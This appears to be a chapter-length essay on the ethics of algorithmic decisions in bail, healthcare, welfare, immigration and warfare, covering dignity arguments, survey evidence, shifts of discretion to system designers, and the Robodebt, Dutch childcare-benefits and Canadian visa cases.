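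Some officials prefer to keep predictors secret so that people can't game them. Jorgensen replies that gaming does harm only if people can easily change the predictor without changing the behaviour it stands for. Students who work to raise their score on a law-school admission test also get better at the reasoning that law schools want. Similarly, a defendant who starts coming to court to lower his risk score is doing what the court wants.

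The harder objection is that forbidding a predictor hurts the people it would have helped. If older defendants miss court less often, a score without age will overstate their risk, and some who would otherwise have gone home will go to jail. They can't control their age either. Jorgensen puts the protections of the rule of law ahead of efficiency, but the dispute is also about which individuals the errors harm.

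Jorgensen expects few uses of prediction in criminal law to meet her conditions, and thinks they rule out the most common bail tools. Sabera's *Beyond “Fairness”* goes further and rejects predictive punishment altogether. It relies on negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish only the guilty, and no more than they deserve. Neither argument depends on whether a person or an algorithm makes the forecast. A magistrate who jails a man because young men from his neighbourhood tend to abscond is also judging him by what others did, and Jorgensen applies her test to cash bail even when no score is involved.

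Munch and Knudsen think the appeal to autonomy misses something, since wrongly locking a person up violates their autonomy without necessarily ignoring their individuality. They think we should consider people's agency, including what people do as members of groups that act together. A man can hardly complain if a court considers what a gang did when he plans robberies with its members, but he can if he merely shares their age and postcode.

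### How individual human decisions are

English magistrates can release a defendant unconditionally, attach conditions or keep the person in custody. Dhami and Ayton (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, found that they could model these bail decisions accurately with a "fast and frugal" tree, which checks a few facts one at a time in a fixed order and stops as soon as one decides the case. In such a tree, a prosecutor's objection to bail might determine the outcome before anything else about the defendant was considered.

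*Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* describes a test in two courts of whether a simple rule or a more complex model based on the principles of due process better predicted judges' decisions. The simple rule did better in both. The judges were "passing the buck" by following what the police, the prosecution and the previous bench had decided, and those earlier decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case. Although humans decided these cases, the defendants' circumstances apparently had little influence on the decisions. A rule can predict decisions without describing how judges think, but a defendant has little reason to care about that difference if her circumstances don't affect the result.

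The Houston evidence is more mixed. Manchanda and colleagues fitted each magistrate's decisions with a decision tree at most five questions deep, covering things such as age, pending cases and earlier bond revocations. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85 per cent of decisions. However, the researchers had first removed about 18 per cent of all cases because no good simple tree could predict them. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66 per cent of decisions before the removal, and a tree fitted afterwards matched 92 per cent. The two trees come from different programs, but removing the cases that break a rule inevitably makes a magistrate appear to follow it more closely.

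Some of the removed cases support the argument for treating people individually. One magistrate released a defendant who had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. Two other defendants, both charged with assaulting a family member, looked alike in the data. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and he got a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance. The other, who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, did not. Other removed cases were clerical errors, so 18 per cent overstates how often the magistrates responded to something particular to the case.

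The magistrates would also struggle to meet Jorgensen's conditions. Age was an important predictor of all 21 magistrates' decisions, and being African American was among the top 15 predictors for 12 of them. That doesn't prove that those 12 considered race, since race may stand in for facts missing from the data, but replacing a score with a magistrate doesn't guarantee that traits people can't control will stop mattering.

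### Human review and like cases

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, proposes a role for human reviewers that doesn't depend on their being better forecasters. He argues that only human judgement can provide individual justice, which he defines as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, explains that a model can't do this because it gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, and adding features only makes the groups of people treated alike smaller.

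Here the demand for a chance to differ does count against algorithms as such. The builder of a conventional model decides in advance which kinds of fact can affect the result, so a defendant can't introduce a new kind. The objection is much weaker against a language model that takes her whole statement as input. Such a model still draws on patterns in what other people wrote and did, but by Hill's argument a magistrate draws on other people's cases too. The remaining difference is that a magistrate can conclude from her case that the court's standard is wrong and depart from it, while a court usually installs a model to apply one standard to everyone.

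Departing from a rule can also be unjust, because justice requires treating like cases alike. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 have an unrecorded fact that ought to change the result, and reviewers spot it in 40 of them. If the reviewers also depart from the rule without good reason in 10 per cent of the 950 ordinary cases, they treat 95 people differently who should have been treated the same. Two people with identical ordinary cases would then get different results 18 per cent of the time. If the rate of unfounded departures were only 2 per cent, 19 people would be wronged, and identical ordinary cases would get different results about 4 per cent of the time. The Houston magistrates agreed with one another on similar cases only slightly more often than not, which suggests that courts shouldn't assume the lower rate of unfounded departures.

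Deciding which cases are alike requires judgement. In Binns's example, a college that believes one group faces greater obstacles might treat a test score of 1500 from that group as equal to 1600 from other applicants. Two people with the same score would then get different results, which is inconsistent only if the college is wrong about the obstacles.

Binns also warns that an institution may apply human judgement unevenly. If an insurer reviews only the refusals that patients contest, only patients who are well enough to write a letter, or who have a relative who will, receive individual justice. Reviewing a random sample of refusals as well would show how many similar mistakes the insurer makes about patients who never complain.

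His definition is probably too strict, because a reason given in one case applies to others. A reviewer who releases a woman because childbirth explains her absence should release the next woman with the same explanation, which means generalising from an earlier case. If such explanations are common, the court can add a question about medical emergencies to its form, so that defendants no longer depend on a reviewer thinking to ask.

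## Whether being decided on by a machine offends dignity

Suppose a court's model predicts better than its magistrates, and the court listens to every defendant's explanation and corrects mistakes quickly. A woman jailed under the model's decision might still object to a machine deciding, even if any magistrate would have jailed her too. People who agree with her often say the decision offends her dignity. "Dignity" has several meanings in this debate, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

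### What dignity means

Dignity can mean a worth that every human being has and nobody can lose. German courts protect it with an "object formula", which forbids the state to make a person a mere object of its actions. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1969 that compulsorily cataloguing someone's entire personality would break this rule (Orwat, 2024, *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*). A machine's decision can't remove this worth, so the complaint has to be that the institution using the machine treats the person as if she didn't have it. Most campaigners against autonomous weapons make this kind of complaint.

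Dignity can also mean a status that other people have to acknowledge. Sharkey cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who thinks dignity was once the rank of a noble and that modern societies have tried to give that rank to everyone. A person keeps this status even when others ignore it, but they wrong her by ignoring it. Arguments about judges and doctors mostly rely on this meaning, because they concern how someone in authority should regard the person in front of them.

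In a third sense, dignity is freedom from humiliation, which people can lose. We say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that the prisoners' worth was always equal to the guards'. Both statements can be true because the first is about humiliation and the second is about worth. Surveys that ask people whether a decision would make them feel like an object are mainly evidence about humiliation, because a patient might feel comfortable with a system that treats her as an object, or humiliated by one that doesn't.

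### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Christine Susienka uses dignity mainly in the sense of status. Susienka argues roughly as follows:

1. Everyone deserves recognition respect, which Stephen Darwall defined in 1977 as the respect due to anyone as a person, whatever their merits.
2. When a judge or doctor makes a decision that could transform someone's life, this respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of it. That person must grasp what the decision means for this particular life, endorse it and take responsibility for it.
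3. A machine can't do this, because it isn't self-conscious, has no emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability.
4. An official who only passes on the machine's answer doesn't do it either.
5. So a person whose case a machine decides doesn't get the respect she deserves, even if the answer is right.

The loss Susienka describes occurs even when the machine makes no mistake, so it differs from other writers' worry that nobody will be to blame for a machine's mistakes. She also objects that AI judges people by what similar people did, but the five steps don't depend on that objection, because they would apply equally to a system that knew everything about the defendant.

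Susienka expects critics to object that she has merely assumed that AI systems aren't agents. She accepts that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that this amounts to taking moral responsibility. She adds that even a machine that could take moral responsibility would lack the relationship that a judge has with a defendant, or a doctor with a patient. The point about relationships is weaker than it looks. A judge has duties to defendants because the state appointed her, and a state could try to appoint a machine instead. But appointment couldn't give a machine the vulnerability that people share, so the argument depends heavily on whether that vulnerability matters.

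She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those about liberty, health and close relationships, and that the public should debate which ones.

### What the argument can withstand

A human decision also wrongs people if it is worse than the machine's would have been. Suppose that out of 1,000 defendants, a magistrate would needlessly jail 100 and a model 60. Keeping the magistrate gives all 1,000 a human decision, but needlessly sends 40 more people to jail. Those 40 could say the court hardly respected them if it knew how to avoid jailing them and chose not to. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and asks only that institutions admit what they are giving up. So on her account, the loss of recognition is a harm to weigh against others.

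A court can often make a magistrate's decisions more accurate by giving her the model's forecast. If she considers the forecast, listens to the defendant and then endorses a decision, she takes responsibility for it. But when she is free to disagree with the model, her decisions may be less accurate than the model's alone, as they were for most of the judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied.

Human decisions can also be cold or contemptuous. The judges who "passed the buck" to the police and the prosecution took little moral responsibility. A bigoted judge does something worse by despising the defendant, which a machine can't do. Susienka acknowledges that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, and she wouldn't stop them from having one.

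The best reply for someone who thinks dignity requires a human judge is that a contemptuous judge could recognise the defendant but refuses to. The defendant can demand that he do better, and other people can discipline him if he doesn't, whereas it makes no sense to demand respect from a machine that can't give it. This explains why his contempt is a wrong, but it doesn't help a defendant who must appear before him tomorrow. A right to a human decision guarantees only a decision-maker who is capable of respect. A court that keeps its magistrates for the sake of dignity should therefore check how they treat people.

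Having an official sign off on a machine's decision may not help. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's description of officials who become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control. She doubts that such officials would often overrule the system, since the institution bought it to save time. By the same reasoning, an official does bear responsibility for a decision that began with a score if he knows the case, could have refused, and is prepared to tell the person that the decision was his.

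The most fundamental objection is that the word "dignity" adds nothing to the argument. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued, as Sharkey reports, that medical ethics could drop the word "without any loss of content". On this view, a defendant who complains of indignity really wants reasons, fair treatment and a chance to reply, and a good enough system could provide all three.

If an insurer wrongly cuts off a man's care, its software could send him an accurate account of the error and full compensation. Many people would still say he hasn't had an apology, because nobody is sorry. Other people's attitudes can therefore matter in their own right, in addition to reasons and fair treatment.

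The comparison works best for decisions that are supposed to express an attitude. A criminal sentence condemns the offender on behalf of the community, and it is hard to see how it can do that if no person does the condemning. Refusing a claim that an insurance contract doesn't cover expresses much less. Susienka would extend the comparison to a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, because so much is at stake for the patient. High stakes are a reason for careful attention, but much of the value of that attention lies in catching mistakes and exceptions, a benefit that accuracy tests can partly measure.

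### The people who hand the decision over

Susienka also claims that handing over such decisions degrades the people who used to make them. She draws on John Dewey's idea that democracies start to break down when citizens lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Judges who apply a law to one person after another have to keep asking whether it is a good law. Juries have sometimes refused to convict people under laws they thought unjust. If a machine applied the law, fewer people would have to ask whether the law is good.

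This claim relies on another meaning of dignity, which Brownsword's *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* describes as something people express when they freely choose to do the right thing. A society could damage it by leaving people too few chances to choose. Brownsword wouldn't ban smart machines for this reason, but he wants international agencies to monitor their effects and national commissions to help each society agree on how to use them.

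The judge's dignity is a poor reason to give a defendant a worse decision, because defendants aren't in court to give judges moral practice. The claim is more convincing when applied to a whole society over many years. If judges stopped sentencing people, few officials would know from experience what it is like to impose a harsh sentence, and legislators would hear fewer complaints about harsh laws. But Susienka offers little direct evidence for this prediction. It also doesn't count against automating any particular decision. If a court automated parking fines and spent the time saved on bail hearings, its judges might exercise more responsibility than before.

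### Killing by machine

The same objection appears in the debate over autonomous weapons, where some governments have adopted it in United Nations talks. Some versions are based on a duty of the people doing the killing, and others on a right of the people they kill.

Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force on its own, even if it could follow the laws of war. He argues that these laws presuppose human combatants who interpret rules and weigh the consequences of their actions, and that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement. According to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, the duty binds states in peacetime as well as in war.

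Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, focuses more on the target's rights. In Sharkey's account, he argues that an autonomous weapon reduces the target to "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He adds that the people on whose behalf the weapon kills lose the chance to act as moral persons, which resembles Susienka's second claim. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that these weapons reduce people to data points and can't understand the value of a life. These arguments all concern inherent worth, and they would still apply if the weapons became very accurate.

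The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher thinks they use the word too broadly. He uses "dignity" for a short list of individual rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated, not to live below a minimum quality of life, and not to be used merely as a means. According to Sharkey's summary, he agrees that autonomous weapons could violate these rights by keeping civilians in constant dread of an unpredictable attack. But missiles and remotely piloted drones can do that too, and he doesn't accept that being killed by a machine is in itself more demeaning. He is less concerned about soldiers, who know what war involves and may be able to opt out, though conscripts often can't.

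Pop makes a related criticism in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross. If dignity rests on people's capacity to choose for themselves, as Kant held, then any weapon that kills or disables someone attacks it. If dignity is a rank, one could argue that being killed by something of lower rank is degrading, but campaigners don't argue this. Adam Saxton adds that war generally sacrifices people for military ends, so a weapon's autonomy can't be the only thing that makes a killing undignified. He opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and wants enough human control for somebody to remain accountable.

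A gunner who fires at a map reference shows why these criticisms are hard to answer. He never sees the people there, and they can't appeal to his humanity. The best reply is that he or his commander at least decided to attack that place at that moment, based on what they knew. A weapon that searches a wide area for hours may kill someone in circumstances nobody has considered. The difference is real, but it is one of degree, and it shrinks if the commander limits the search to one road for ten minutes.

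Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend dignity in several ways, but that other weapons and technologies do too. She thinks dignity is useful for campaigning because people react strongly to the word, but too vague to be the main argument for a ban. When the president of the South Korean university KAIST promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", for example, it was unclear whether he was ruling out all military research or only some of it. She prefers to argue mainly that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters or judge whether a military gain justifies the harm. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* takes the opposite view. Sharkey's preferred argument is clearer, but unlike the dignity argument, it would no longer hold if machines learned to make these judgements, which she doubts they ever will.

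Susienka deliberately concentrates on courts and hospitals, where there is usually more time and officials already have duties of care to the people they decide about. Her argument is stronger there than on a battlefield. A defendant loses more than an enemy soldier does when a machine decides, because the court has promised the defendant a hearing and armies make no similar promise to their enemies.

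### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who judge should be liable to judgement themselves, under the same process and with the same effects. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I". Judgement is then something citizens do to one another as part of governing themselves. An AI judge is not liable to judgement in this way, and they say the legal system will be ready for AI judges only when AIs can also be defendants.

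In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role reversibility is a reason to keep some human judgement even if machines become better in every measurable way. They add that it makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. Someone who shows mercy is entitled to punish and decides not to, whereas a system programmed to reduce sentences whenever certain conditions hold is applying a more lenient rule.

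Many judges, however, could become defendants only in theory. A well-paid magistrate who sets bail at 500 dollars knows that she would never spend a night in jail for lack of that sum. The rule formally applies to her, but is unlikely to make her feel vulnerable. Juries come closer to the ideal, at least if courts choose them from the whole population.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, if the aim is to stop those in power from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves, a panel of randomly chosen citizens could set the threshold for a bail model that would also score them if the police arrested them. This would address indifference to the burdens of jail, perhaps better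 than a wealthy magistrate would. It wouldn't provide mercy in a particular case, because the panel would never meet the defendant. Mercy can also be unfair, since a judge may feel it more readily for defendants who resemble him.

### What people say when asked

Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, tested how people think a machine's decision would make them feel. They recruited 743 North American adults online and kept the 478 who passed attention checks. Each participant read two or three of 20 short stories and imagined being the patient. The stories involved a diagnosis (of an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer) or a scarce resource (a kidney or a ventilator). They varied in whether a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" made the decision, and in whether the patient got the diagnosis or resource.

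The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, based on 1,191 responses. Higher is better for respectful treatment and worse for feeling dehumanised.

| Decision | Respectful treatment: human | Respectful treatment: AI | Dehumanised: human | Dehumanised: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis made | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Resource given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
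| Resource refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

People felt more dehumanised by the AI in every row, even when comparing an AI that gave them a kidney or ventilator with a person who refused them one. The difference between human and AI in respectful treatment was statistically significant only for diagnoses. When the decision was about a scarce resource, whether people got it mattered more than who decided. One participant wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result". Another, refused by a human, complained of being treated "as a number in an equation".

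These effects are clear but moderate, and most of the AI's ratings are near 3, the middle of the scale. The participants were also imagining an app that decided alone. In an interview for Hospital + Healthcare's *AI in health* (2022), Formosa said the experience could be quite different if a doctor took the symptoms, consulted the AI and presented the result in person. He also thought patients who expect a doctor to judge them, such as smokers or people with a mental illness, might be more comfortable with an AI.

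In nine studies for *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked online participants directly whether machines should make such decisions. In most of the studies, participants rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for one particular decision-maker to decide.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
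| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

The participants preferred a human even when the machine's decision turned out well, seemingly in part because they thought machines could neither think fully nor feel. The parole question probably exaggerates the aversion, because participants read that parole depends partly on remorse and on victims' emotional testimony, which they might expect a computer to miss. Some stories also described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", though the result was similar when Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without that phrase.

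The researchers then tested ways to reduce the aversion. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it claim to feel emotions didn't make it significantly more acceptable. Restricting it to advice was more effective. Of 100 people, 4 wanted the machine to decide about the surgery, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the machine's recommendation.

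Accuracy made the largest difference when people could compare a doctor with a machine. When both succeeded 75 per cent of the time, 7 per cent of people chose the machine, but 72 per cent chose it when its success rate was 95 per cent. The other 28 per cent still preferred the doctor, who would fail five times as often. But when people rated only one decision-maker, raising its success rate to 95 per cent had no significant effect. Most patients and defendants face only one decision-maker, so an institution can't assume that better results will make them accept a machine.

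In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues also found that British participants preferred health staff to computer programs, but switched if the program performed well enough, especially at avoiding bias and error. Participants thought programs were better than staff at avoiding bias and error, but worse at thinking and feeling. Some of the aversion may be to how people expect a machine to reason. In four studies with 2,604 people, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found that participants distrusted advisers, human or artificial, who reasoned in a utilitarian way, seeking the greatest total benefit even at some people's expense.

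These surveys are good evidence that many people would feel diminished by a machine's decision, and that many of them would still accept one if it were accurate enough. They can't show whether a machine's decision fails to respect someone's worth, because people can be wrong about how others ought to treat them. Most participants were also imagining themselves as patients or judging somebody else's case, so defendants who have faced a hostile judge might answer differently.

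### A test for one case

An institution can make the question manageable by asking what a particular person would lack if a machine made the same decision, and whether the institution could provide that in another way. Orwat cites a similar criterion from German constitutional law. The lawyer Wolfram Höfling suggests judging whether the state has violated the dignity of someone in its power by asking whether other safeguards still secure her position as a person with a will of her own.

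Suppose an insurer's system stops paying for an 86-year-old woman's nursing-home care after 17 days, and a careful physician would have chosen the same day. She might not have been given a reason, which the insurer can send her in plain language. She might also have had no chance to explain that she lives alone up two flights of stairs, so someone has to ask about her home before the decision takes effect. Perhaps nobody at the insurer has understood what going home would mean for her and decided that it is right. A physician with the power to extend her care could do that by reading her file, and then telephone her with his decision. It is hard to name anything important she would then gain if he had also worked out the 17 days himself.

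The system's decision should be compared with the one she would really have got from the insurer's physicians. If they approve 60 refusals a morning without opening the files, she loses almost no recognition when the system replaces them. Either way, she has a good complaint, and the telephone call would answer it.

The test gives a different answer for a man facing life in prison. The court can explain a machine's sentence to him, have a judge read it aloud and allow an appeal. But no person with the power to show mercy would have listened to him and concluded that he deserved to spend his life in prison. The court could fix that only by having a judge consider the sentence afresh, with the power to change it, and then the judge would be making the decision.

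## Where discretion and responsibility go when an institution automates

Discretion is the room to decide a case differently from the standard rule. A judge who can change a sentence has it, and so do many officials of much lower rank. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. A legislature can promise benefits to people who are looking for work, but a clerk decides whether each applicant has looked hard enough. Clerks have too many cases for the time available, so they invent routines, which in Lipsky's words "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

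Somebody still has to make these choices when software replaces the clerks. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced who took over the choices in two Dutch agencies.

### From the counter to the code

The officials who awarded Dutch student grants used to know many of their applicants and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

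In the mid-1960s the office bought computers to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the rules became more detailed. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, clerks only typed in the data from students' forms, and ten years later students were starting to enter it themselves.

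| | Street-level office | Screen-level office | System-level office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch student grants | Before the mid-1960s | Formally from 1986 | Emerging from about 1996 |
| Human part in each case | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Most important staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Staff's room to depart from the rule | Ample | Little | None |

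Bovens and Zouridis see a gain in automation, because officials no longer look out of the window to check who came by car. But they think the discretion has moved to the system's designers, who decide how to define a vague term and how to link one agency's data to another's. The designers of the student-grant system built in an interpretation of the travel-expenses rules that a court later rejected. Such a misreading, like the choice of a threshold, affects everyone whose case the system handles.

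### One claim in two offices

Suppose a woman packs fruit for the first half of the tax year, earning A$1,000 a fortnight, until the packing shed closes. She then claims unemployment benefit. The benefits office asks for a certificate from her employer, who has left town.

In a street-level office she explains this to a clerk. He can call her old manager, accept her last payslip in place of the certificate, or send her away until she finds it. He may be generous because he knows the shed has closed, or strict because he dislikes her manner, and the clerk at the next desk might do the opposite.

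In a system-level office, she applies on a website. Two years earlier, a designer decided that the program would reject any claim without a certificate, perhaps without thinking about employers who disappear. The program rejects her claim and those of everyone else who worked at the shed. No official is there to dislike her manner, but no official knows about the shed either. The help desk can explain the form but can't accept a payslip in place of the certificate. The designer could fix the problem for everybody in an afternoon if the help desk can reach him and he has the authority to change the rule.

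*Digital Discretion*, a research review, suggests that moving discretion into computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones.

In 2002 Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to suit laws with an "if this, then that" structure better than laws that tell officials to weigh several interests. An agency could now let a language model process the woman's explanation and accept her payslip, but the designers would then exercise discretion through the instructions and examples they gave the model.

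### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began an automated search for overpaid benefits, which became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The department obtained each person's yearly earnings from the tax office.
2. A program divided the total evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared each fortnight's share with the earnings the person had reported at the time.
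4. If the share was larger, the department invited the person to show that the reported figure was right.
5. If the person didn't, the department demanded money back.

The fruit packer earned A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. She truthfully reported no earnings for the 13 fortnights after the shed closed, but the average makes it look as though she hid A$500 each time. Suppose her benefit was A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$150.

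| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit she was due | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortnights 1–13, working | A$1,000 | A$500 | Did not claim | Did not claim |
| Fortnights 14–26, out of work | A$0 | A$500 | A$600 | A$425 |

The department would demand 13 × A$175, or A$2,275, and could add a 10 per cent penalty, although she owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight but fails for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford writes in Austaxpolicy that it is particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, and a lawyer told LSJ, a legal journal, that a yearly figure cannot establish what someone earned in a given fortnight.

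Before Robodebt, officials seldom averaged incomes, and usually did so with the person's agreement. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how compliance officers used to examine the file and ask employers for information. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each year. Robodebt's planners targeted 866,857 possible overpayments over three years, with as little human involvement as possible. They expected people to find evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier. A staff member reported in 2017 that officers weren't allowed to check the program's results against evidence that people or their employers had already supplied.

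Officials had good reason to expect trouble. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95 per cent of them differed, according to a summary of the royal commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That year a government lawyer also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". In 2017 officials misled the Ombudsman, an independent investigator of complaints about government, who then found that the scheme complied with the law. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal also ruled against averaging in many individual cases. The government did not stop relying on averaging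 alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the method were unlawful.

The Australian government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money, and found that neither responsible department had carried out a substantive review of the scheme in response to these deaths. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

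Robodebt was a fixed rule, not a learned model or even an actuarial rule, because it predicted nothing from past cases. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the commission's description of "a system of business rules" that stayed the same until a person changed it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that hand-written algorithms behave more predictably than those derived from data. Anyone could have found this fault by working through one example. A learned model might have better estimated who had been overpaid, but somebody would still have had to find out what each person earned.

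### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model to give benefit applications a risk score. The model was trained on earlier applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that nobody told the officials doing the checks why a family had scored highly.

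People made the decisions that followed. Officials made parents repay the whole year's benefit if they couldn't document a small part of their own contribution. They also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence and refused them payment plans. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019. A parliamentary committee condemned the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

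An invented example separates the model's part from the officials'. Suppose 1,000 families of Dutch nationals and 1,000 families of foreign nationals each receive €10,000. Because of the model's scores, officials check 20 families in the first group and 100 in the second. In each group, half of the families they check can't document €200.

| What officials demand | Total from Dutch nationals | Total from foreign nationals |
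|---|---|---|
| The undocumented €200 | €2,000 | €10,000 |
| The whole €10,000 | €100,000 | €500,000 |

The model explains the fivefold difference between the columns, and the officials' rule explains the fiftyfold difference between the rows. Checking families at random would have removed the discrimination but still ruined some families. If the rule had been proportionate, the discrimination would still have been wrong, but it would have cost each family far less.

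Many of the worst-treated families came to officials' attention through fraud investigations of whole childcare agencies rather than through the model, so the affair was not simply an algorithm's failure. But the model did make the officials' work worse, because it gave them suspicions without any reasons they could test.

### Waiting for a Canadian visa

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a system with much better safeguards. Canada's immigration department uses a learned decision tree to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The system can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one, and officers don't see the system's rules or its analysis. The department has published an official assessment that rates the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

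The researchers compared this assessment with 3,227 posts from Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. About 5 per cent were in groups specifically about these visas. One person described a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada and had C$1,500 for a stop of about four hours, but was refused partly for insufficient funds. Others asked how much money they should show in the bank or whether an American visa would speed things up. Applicants also tried to work out how long they would wait as the official estimate rose from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared that another refusal would harm their later chances.

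Das and colleagues identify three asymmetries. The institution can inspect how the system decides, while applicants have to guess. The same rules can subject people from different countries to different delays and scrutiny. An effect that the department classes as moderate and reversible can make someone lose a job offer or keep a family from attending a wedding.

The study draws on roughly 160 posts by people who chose to write them, and who generally couldn't know whether the algorithm had affected their cases. Officers made the refusals, so applicants would be guessing about bank balances even without the algorithm, which is more likely to affect who waits. Applicants with routine cases gain most from automatic approval. Whether others gain too depends on what officers do with the time they save, which the study doesn't measure. The study does show that a system can leave applicants with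 no idea how much money is enough, even when an auditor can follow every branch of its decision tree.

### Whether anyone is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and foresee how it would behave. The makers of a learning machine don't write its final rules, and its operators can't fully predict them, so it may cause harm for which we can't fairly hold anyone responsible.

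In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong target, the commander didn't choose the target, and punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

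Robodebt doesn't fit this description, because it used no machine learning and officials knew what averaging did. The Dutch case fits only in part. No one wrote the model's final weights, but people gave it nationality as an input and demanded the €10,000.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which the wrong person takes the blame. She coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Yeung applied to officials who sign off on a machine's decisions. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers at the expense of the nearest human. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Pilots who had come to depend on automation suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves, and they received much of the blame.

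Similarly, the British Post Office prosecuted its branch postmasters for fraud based on figures from its accounting software, Horizon, and courts sent some of them to prison. According to CCR Voices, the Post Office and the software's maker, Fujitsu, had deliberately concealed the software's faults. In Robodebt, the person nearest the system was often the benefit recipient, who had to disprove an unfounded figure generated by the department's program.

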